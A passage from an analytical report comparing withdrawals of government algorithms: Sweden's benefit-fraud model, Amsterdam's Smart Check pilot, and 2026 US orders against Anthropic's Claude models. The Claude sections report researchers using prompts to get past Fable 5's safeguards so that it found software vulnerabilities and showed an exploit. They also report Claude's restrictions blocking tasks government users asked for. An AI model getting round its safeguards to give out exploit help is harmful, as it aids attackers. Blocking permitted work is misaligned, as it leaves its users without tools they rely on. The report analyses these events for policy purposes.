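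The invented model in the first table passes both tests. Women make half the claims there but account for two thirds of both the flags and the mistakes found. When Lighthouse Reports ran the procedure on the 2017 data, only people with degrees failed the first test, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. Men were about 44 per cent of the random sample, so the real model could have selected three and a half times as many women as men before anyone had to look further.

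The agency already checked random claims, so it could have run a better test with little extra work. Amsterdam tested its own welfare-fraud model for bias. But few Swedish agencies compare outcomes between ethnic groups, according to *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, on seven agencies including Försäkringskassan. Several were unsure whether data protection law let them use the necessary records. Försäkringskassan did more than most, for example by having colleagues listen to one another's calls for signs of unequal treatment. This can reveal a biased caseworker, but not whether the model sends caseworkers too many women.

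The agency also argued that its models were more accurate than random selection, which is probably true, and that it had a duty to fight fraud. It estimated that it wrongly paid out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) of this benefit a year, including SEK 800 million to parents who cheated. The overpayments were real, but caseworkers had checked a random sample of claims only for mistakes, not for intent, so the agency did not know how much parents had taken deliberately. It counted every claim with two or more wrong days as fraud. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the claims with mistakes were fraudulent. A four-day rule would have cut the figure to about 6 per cent.

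Its last argument was that openness would help people cheat. That is a fair reason to keep a model's inputs secret but a poor one to withhold results broken down by sex or birthplace, since applicants can't change either to avoid an investigation.

### The data protection inquiry

On 19 June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry and cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason. In its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked how the agency selected parents for checks, whether it used AI, whose data it processed and whether it had assessed the risks to their privacy. IMY wanted answers by 22 August and noted that it could issue a reprimand, an order or a fine.

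The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had stopped a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY closed the case on 18 November. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explained that it saw no reason to investigate further because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped.

An agency spokesperson told the trade publication Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that the agency had stopped using the model "to assess whether it complies with the new European AI regulation", and would not restart it because the agency now received absence data from employers. By this account, the agency first suspended the model and then abandoned it. The agency did not concede that the model had discriminated.

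Neither reason explains the timing, because the EU's AI Act had come into force in August 2024 and the law on absence data in January 2025. IMY's letter was the new development that summer, and it probably triggered the decision, although the agency has not said so. The agency had not withdrawn the model in the seven years after ISF's report or the seven months after the journalists' article, but the article led to the withdrawal indirectly by prompting the inquiry.

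### No ruling and no redress

No court or authority found the model unlawful. IMY gave no view in its decision on the agency's roughly twelve years of use. IMY presumably had limited staff time, and an order to stop would have had no effect because the agency had already stopped using the model. But a finding would have helped people who wanted to complain about past investigations, and it would have guided other agencies with similar models. Closing a case as soon as a system is switched off also gives an agency under inquiry an easy way to avoid a ruling.

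Individual complaints were unlikely to produce one either. The Equality Ombudsman can examine this agency's decisions, but individual complaints guide what it investigates. Parents did not know when the model had flagged them, so they could hardly complain about it. Riksrevisionen found that no complaint about ethnic discrimination in decisions had led to consequences for any of the seven agencies.

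IMY ordered no remedy for people the agency had investigated without cause, and the agency does not appear to have offered one. The agency said in 2024 that flagged applicants would still receive any benefit they were entitled to. If so, the harm to them was mainly the delay and the investigation itself. That is harder to remedy than Robodebt's debts, which could be cancelled. The agency could at least have told these people that the model had selected them.

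### What replaced the model

Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om uppgiftsskyldighet i fråga om frånvaro* (2024), employers must report the dates on which employees missed work to care for children, and the tax authority passes these reports to Försäkringskassan. In April 2026 Försäkringskassan told the government that the records were central to a new risk profile for selecting claims, and that it was too early to know whether the profile was more accurate. It was using several data-driven profiles for the same benefit. The agency had therefore given up one model but still scored claims for risk. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes this scoring as an integrated part of the agency's work, and also describes an internal review of AI models for legal compliance. The agency does not appear to have published figures on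 whom the new profile selects.

Withdrawing the model probably cost the agency little money. The agency estimates that all its checks can prevent or recover only about a tenth of what it wrongly pays out. In 2025, the year it dropped the model, the share of randomly checked claims that contained mistakes fell from about 20 per cent to 13. The agency credits publicity campaigns about extra checks, which Försäkringskassan's *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026) also calls successful.

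The agency now wants to compare every claim with the employer's record before paying, which it thinks could prevent up to SEK 1 billion of wrong payments a year. The records arrive too late for this, because the agency normally learns of a January absence in March. It has asked for a law that would make employers report absences by the end of the month in which they dock the pay, and correct errors at once.

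This would be fairer than a risk score, because every parent would face the same check on whether they were at work on the day they claimed for. A daily record is also much better evidence than the averaged income that Robodebt used. But the record can still be wrong, and a parent whose employer forgets to report an absence would have to wait for the money while the agency investigates.

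## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot, 2023

Amsterdam built a machine-learning model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it, could not rule out that it was discriminating, and abandoned it that November. Unlike the Swedish agency, Amsterdam cooperated with journalists. It gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on records that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

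The city had good reason to be careful. It had once scored applicants with a cruder system that treated their education, neighbourhood and gender as risk factors. National officials using a fraud-detection algorithm had also wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over childcare benefits, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, traces Smart Check from its start in 2019.

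Caseworkers at the time read every application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening and flag fewer people, with fewer mistakes. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

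### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that in its simplest form scores each fact about an applicant separately and adds up the scores. Officials could therefore see how much each fact contributed to the total, which is difficult with most machine-learning models.

Suppose the model starts every application at −0.3. It adds 0.4 for a man who has claimed welfare before and 0.5 because he has three addresses on file, then subtracts 0.2 for his low assets. The total is 0.4, which the model converts to a risk score of 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>), or 0.60. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so his application goes to an investigator. If he had two addresses and they added only 0.2, his score would be 0.52 and he would not be flagged.

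The real model used 15 features, including income, assets, housing, the number of addresses and any earlier claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, because postcodes can indirectly indicate a person's ethnicity.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. The city admitted that staff had used subjective judgement in labelling cases as worth investigating, so the model could learn their prejudices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

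### The first version and its correction

Before testing for bias, the city had to choose a measure. These figures for the original model show how much the choice mattered:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| People wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| People wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
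| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch people. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly and thought the last one was mainly about efficiency. But that choice has a weakness, because only 40 per cent of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate, against 53 per cent of the Dutch group. If the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group, it would pass the city's test but still flag about 26 per cent of the Dutch people and 35 per cent of the non-Dutch people whose applications were in order.

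In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people and women more often than men.

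The team tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. For example, suppose investigators found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. A developer can count each of those 60 cases as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, which makes about 50 problem cases in each group. The developer then swaps the weights for the cases without problems, counting each non-Western case as 1.25 and each Western one as 0.83, so those also come to about 50 in each group. Nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to rely on features that stand in for it.

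After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In the city's tests, it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might now be fair to migrants overall but still unfair to migrant women.

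### The live pilot

In 2023 the city began using the reweighted model on incoming applications, so a flag could now lead to a real investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, gives the planned dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot between June and August. One staff member checked each flag before a full investigation began, and another made the final decision on the benefit.

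The biases seen in the first version had reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

These gaps may have been based on few people. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a gap of 22 per cent would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the chance would be closer to one in thirty. In its own evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive, according to its research website, openresearch.amsterdam.

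The cause of the reversal is unclear. It may have been chance. Reweighting might also have overcorrected for nationality, although that would not easily explain the change from men to women. The people who applied in summer 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021. Staff, whose judgement determined which flags counted as wrong, may also have judged flags differently once they were handling live cases.

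Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict as well. The city's evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the model was hardly any better at identifying applications that deserved one. The journalists' account is more convincing because it rests on figures the city calculated for them and fits a known fault in the threshold. In the training data, where about half the cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 meant a slightly better than even chance that a case did. If only 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve investigation, the same score means a chance of roughly 9 per cent. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

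The comparison with caseworkers was weak. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the model's results with how caseworkers had handled earlier applications. It could have learned more by having caseworkers independently screen a random share of the pilot's applications.

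### How the project ended

The city had decided beforehand to judge the pilot on whether the model treated applicants without bias and whether it chose cases better than caseworkers did. The team knew it would lose the project if it couldn't correct the bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to "see if it was going to work" and had not committed to continuing regardless of the outcome.

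This was more than most of the agencies in the earlier cases had done, but the standard was vague. The city required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, and no pilot can provide that. A sample of applications can show only that any bias is probably smaller than some amount, and neither the register entry nor the city's later account states how much bias the city would have accepted. The local audit office raised the same problem in autumn 2023, when it urged the executive to discuss with the city council how much certainty to seek. The executive agreed in its reply of 10 October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and planned that discussion for the first half of 2024.

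In early November de Zwart formally advised the city and its council to stop Smart Check, arguing that the need for the model did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot.

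The alderman later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. His officials' evaluation was less definite. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes growing political pressure. Council members first saw the full evaluation in committee in early 2024. Two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session in March, and on 17 April the council agreed with the alderman. The council had played a much smaller part in starting the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the city told members about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work on it.

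Stopping was easy partly because the pilot had an end date. The Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use from September 2023, so it had probably been off for two months or more when Groot Wassink spoke. He was refusing to restart it, and no payments depended on his decision. The city also still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications, whereas Arkansas told a court that it had no lawful way to go back to using its nurses.

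The city had little financial reason to continue. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, which together came to less than a quarter of one year's projected savings. Those savings were still a forecast, so the city apparently had no budget gap to fill, whereas Robodebt's officials had been under pressure to deliver savings. Groot Wassink also had few past decisions to defend, since the model had been in live use for only a few months.

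### Whether the pilot should have run at all

The project's supporters could reasonably call this a success because the city tested an idea on a limited number of people, looked for harm, and stopped when it could not rule harm out. De Koning believed the tests were worthwhile partly because they exposed the caseworkers' biases.

The people the model would score had told the city much earlier to stop, through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and after two more meetings it still objected. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using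 applicants' year of birth. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project.

The city responded by removing age and some other variables, then continued. This improved the model, but the city had treated an objection to the whole project as advice on its design. If scoring everyone to find a few wrongdoers is disproportionate, it remains so when the error rates are equal for men and women. Even a successful pilot could not have settled whether the scoring was proportionate.

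The 3 per cent figure is a less decisive argument than it looks, because caseworkers were already reading every application and sending some honest people for investigation. A model that halved those investigations might have intruded on applicants less. The Participation Council didn't think the existing process was fair either. When journalists asked Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said it existed.

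Its objection is strongest against the live pilot. The city had found serious bias in the model's first version and tested the corrected version only on old applications. It could have run the corrected model on new applications while caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate, as it had done in a different form in 2022. Investigators could then have examined a sample of the applications flagged by the model and by caseworkers, without consequences for the applicants. This would have taken staff time, but it would probably have revealed the low threshold, and perhaps the reversed bias, before any applicant was investigated because of the model. It would not have satisfied the Participation Council, which opposed the scoring itself. The city abolished that body in 2024, after the executive proposed doing so in December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

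### Back to the caseworkers

The city returned to manual screening, which its own analysis had shown was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. The model had also wrongly flagged these groups more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because the old process had biases of its own. Groot Wassink could defend the choice because the pilot had produced no clear evidence that the model was better, but the city had held the model to a standard that its caseworkers did not meet.

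Amsterdam has done less to test caseworkers' decisions for bias since the pilot. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from Groot Wassink to the council in 2024, lists the safeguards against bias in manual decisions. A second person checks each decision, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about religion or origin. None of these safeguards measures whom caseworkers wrongly flag. A note in the draft suggests possibly referring to the Smart Check analysis, which did measure this.

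Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

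## Two US government orders against Claude models, 2026

In 2026 the US government twice forced the withdrawal of AI models made by Anthropic, a San Francisco company. In February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company refused to allow two military uses of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two new Claude models because it feared that people could get around the models' safeguards. Trump's order went to deployers, the agencies that used Claude, while the Commerce Department's went to the developer. Unlike Amsterdam's fraud model, Claude was already part of some agencies' daily work.

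### The dispute over military uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

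That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

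Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, objected to any supplier having a veto over the military. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that all agencies must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Three days later Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation.

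### How agencies removed Claude

The agencies moved at very different speeds:

| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked its staff's access to Claude | 27 February |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Announced the removal of Anthropic from USAi, an AI platform for agencies, and from a list of approved suppliers | 27 February |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model | 28 February |
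| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | By the end of the next week |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received further guidance | 3 March |
| State Department | Moved its chatbot to an OpenAI model | Early March |
| Pentagon | Ordered removal within 180 days | 5 March |

An agency can quickly block a website or a chatbot, but it may not know what else will stop working. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling employees to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

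The State Department kept its internal chatbot, StateChat, running by replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 within days with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reported from an internal document that the switch set the chatbot's data back to May 2024. A source said the Claude version's data had run to June 2025. A diplomat who asked about a government elected in late 2024 might therefore get an answer that left it out.

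Replacing Claude was harder for the Pentagon. Users there warned that it could take up to 18 months, three times as long as Trump had allowed, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks, and staff had built it into software development, analysis and internal automation.

Suppose a logistics office uses Claude to turn mechanics' repair notes into entries in a parts database. Its staff have spent months refining the instructions, and the database is set up for entries in the format Claude produces. A different model may write dates another way or misread an abbreviation that Claude read correctly. To switch, the office has to rewrite its instructions, run the new model on old notes, compare the errors and fix the connection to the database. Security officials must then certify the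 changed system before anyone can use it on a classified network, and each of these steps might take longer than buying the new model.

The users who gave the 18-month estimate were unnamed and may have had a motive to exaggerate, since many liked Claude. But sources told Capacity that the Pentagon, which had used Claude to support operations in the conflict with Iran, was still using it after the blacklisting. In late June, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving to find other providers.

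One company with a contract at the Food and Drug Administration replaced Claude with a competitor's model, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

### The injunction and the two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. One law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Anthropic contested that designation, along with Trump's order, in the federal district court in San Francisco. It contested the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

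On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation challenged in her court. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. In April GSA announced that it was withdrawing its February decision and returning Anthropic's models to its chatbot and list of suppliers. Civilian agencies could use Claude again less than six weeks after many had removed it.

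By contrast, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a conflict. MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

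The government had meanwhile retreated from Hegseth's post, which implied that contractors could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the Pentagon or as a tool to write software for a national security system. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department told Lin that contractors could use Claude for unrelated work. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, the department also said that the designation at issue in that case would not prevent the software use.

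### What the judges made of the evidence

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither once the Pentagon had installed a model, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

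The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss tampering. The record also did not show that Hegseth had considered any milder measure, although the law required him to find that none was reasonably available.

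Lin also doubted that officials believed what they had written. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "we are very close here". By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually skilled in cybersecurity. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond first.

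The judge rejected part of Anthropic's case, finding that it had not shown that Trump lacked the constitutional power to give his order. On one claim she also ruled for five agencies, including Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that their decisions were final. She ruled against the Treasury on the same claim because it had announced that it was terminating all use of Claude. An agency that doubts the legality of an order to withdraw a system therefore has a reason to suspend the system before terminating its use.

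On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

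Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts applied different laws, but they also seem to have read some of the same events differently. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. According to the government, the disagreement over the operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

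Katsas's concern was reasonable. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, and a restriction can cause a failure even if the supplier declares it openly. That is a good reason to replace the supplier on systems the military depends on, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. The concern does little to justify removing Claude from the Treasury, but the D.C. Circuit was not deciding that question.

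Anthropic's supporters in the case came from several political camps. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google. On the government's side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

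On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. The government has also appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

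### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that redirect many requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5.21 pm on a Friday, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers.

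Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had imposed export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. In its statement, Anthropic mentioned "national security authorities" but no particular statute. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models, and that people could use them for cyberattacks. To address such concerns, Trump had signed an executive order ten days earlier asking developers to voluntarily let officials review certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release.

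Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The same order a year later would probably have been much more disruptive, because customers would have had time to build the model into their systems, as the Pentagon had done with earlier models.

### How serious the bypass was

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was a minor failure. It said that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

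If that is right, disabling Fable 5 denied attackers nothing that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of testing before the launch, in which the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute took part. No tester had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. (A jailbreak is any technique for getting around a model's safeguards.)

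The comparison with weaker models is the right test of what the reported examples could do, but it doesn't settle the government's wider concern. Someone else might use a similar method to obtain more than the researchers did. The underlying model was also unusually dangerous if, as Anthropic claimed, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of these special abilities.

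Outsiders can't easily judge between them. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had strong commercial reasons to play down the finding, with a stock market listing ahead. The government published no technical case. Its letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. This suggests the original safeguards were good, but it doesn't show whether an 18-day suspension was too long for checking them.

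Anthropic warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, new releases would halt across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. That conclusion follows if the government's rule was that any bypass justifies a recall, but the government had not stated its rule. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

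### How the models came back

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had earlier resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

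On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He did not mention any change for Fable 5 in his letter. The government had therefore cleared the version with weaker safeguards while the one with stronger safeguards stayed unavailable. This makes sense if officials were worried about who could use the model, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

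Anthropic's main technical change while the models were suspended was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company said that the new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic already blocked many requests that were probably innocent as a safety margin, so that someone who got slightly past the classifier would still be far from anything harmful.

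Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release. It would notify officials of serious jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publishing. It committed staff and computing power to joint research, and set up a programme for outside researchers to report new jailbreaks.

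The order affected other developers. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI, at the administration's request, initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved.

### Contract terms and security risks

Officials cited national security for both orders, but they had nearly opposite complaints. In February they objected that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, while in June they feared that its restrictions were too easy to get around.

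The February dispute was about who should decide how the military uses Claude, so testing the model could not have settled it. Nobody claimed that Claude had developed a new fault. The restrictions were older than the dispute, and Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" three days before Trump's order. Either one side had to give way or the Pentagon had to find another supplier. In June, both sides could examine a specific weakness, and Anthropic could change the safeguards and let the government test them again.

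The timing of the orders also fits these different grounds. Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security but wanted its services for up to six more months. The two positions can be consistent, since removing a tool abruptly can endanger the operations that rely on it, but the delay is hard to reconcile with a real fear of imminent sabotage. Lutnick allowed no transition, as one would expect from an official who thought the danger was immediate.

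### A scale for judging safeguard failures

Anthropic argued that the June dispute was partly a result of having no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Developers had no common way to decide which ones to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It proposed a scale with four criteria, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores low if | A jailbreak scores high if |
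|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow tasks | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

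The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. A technique that anyone can copy from a website, but that only helps users find bugs a free tool would also find, would score high on discoverability and low on capability gain. A developer could probably fix it while the model stayed in use. A technique that reliably helps experts break into many kinds of system would be far more urgent, even if only a few people knew it.

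On Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on breadth, and low on capability gain because weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, the government would have had to say which of those scores it disputed. It might still have disputed them, since the capability gain score depends on which existing tools are used for comparison, and the breadth score depends on how thoroughly testers have tried the technique on other tasks. The companies drafting the scale also sell AI models, so they have an interest in low scores. An independent body could do the scoring, or a government laboratory could repeat the tests.

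The proposal does not set a score at which a developer should suspend a model, or at which a government could order it to. Amsterdam's test for bias had no such threshold either. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example was a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, and most people would want a developer to act well before that.

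## What evidence should be enough, and what sets off the decision

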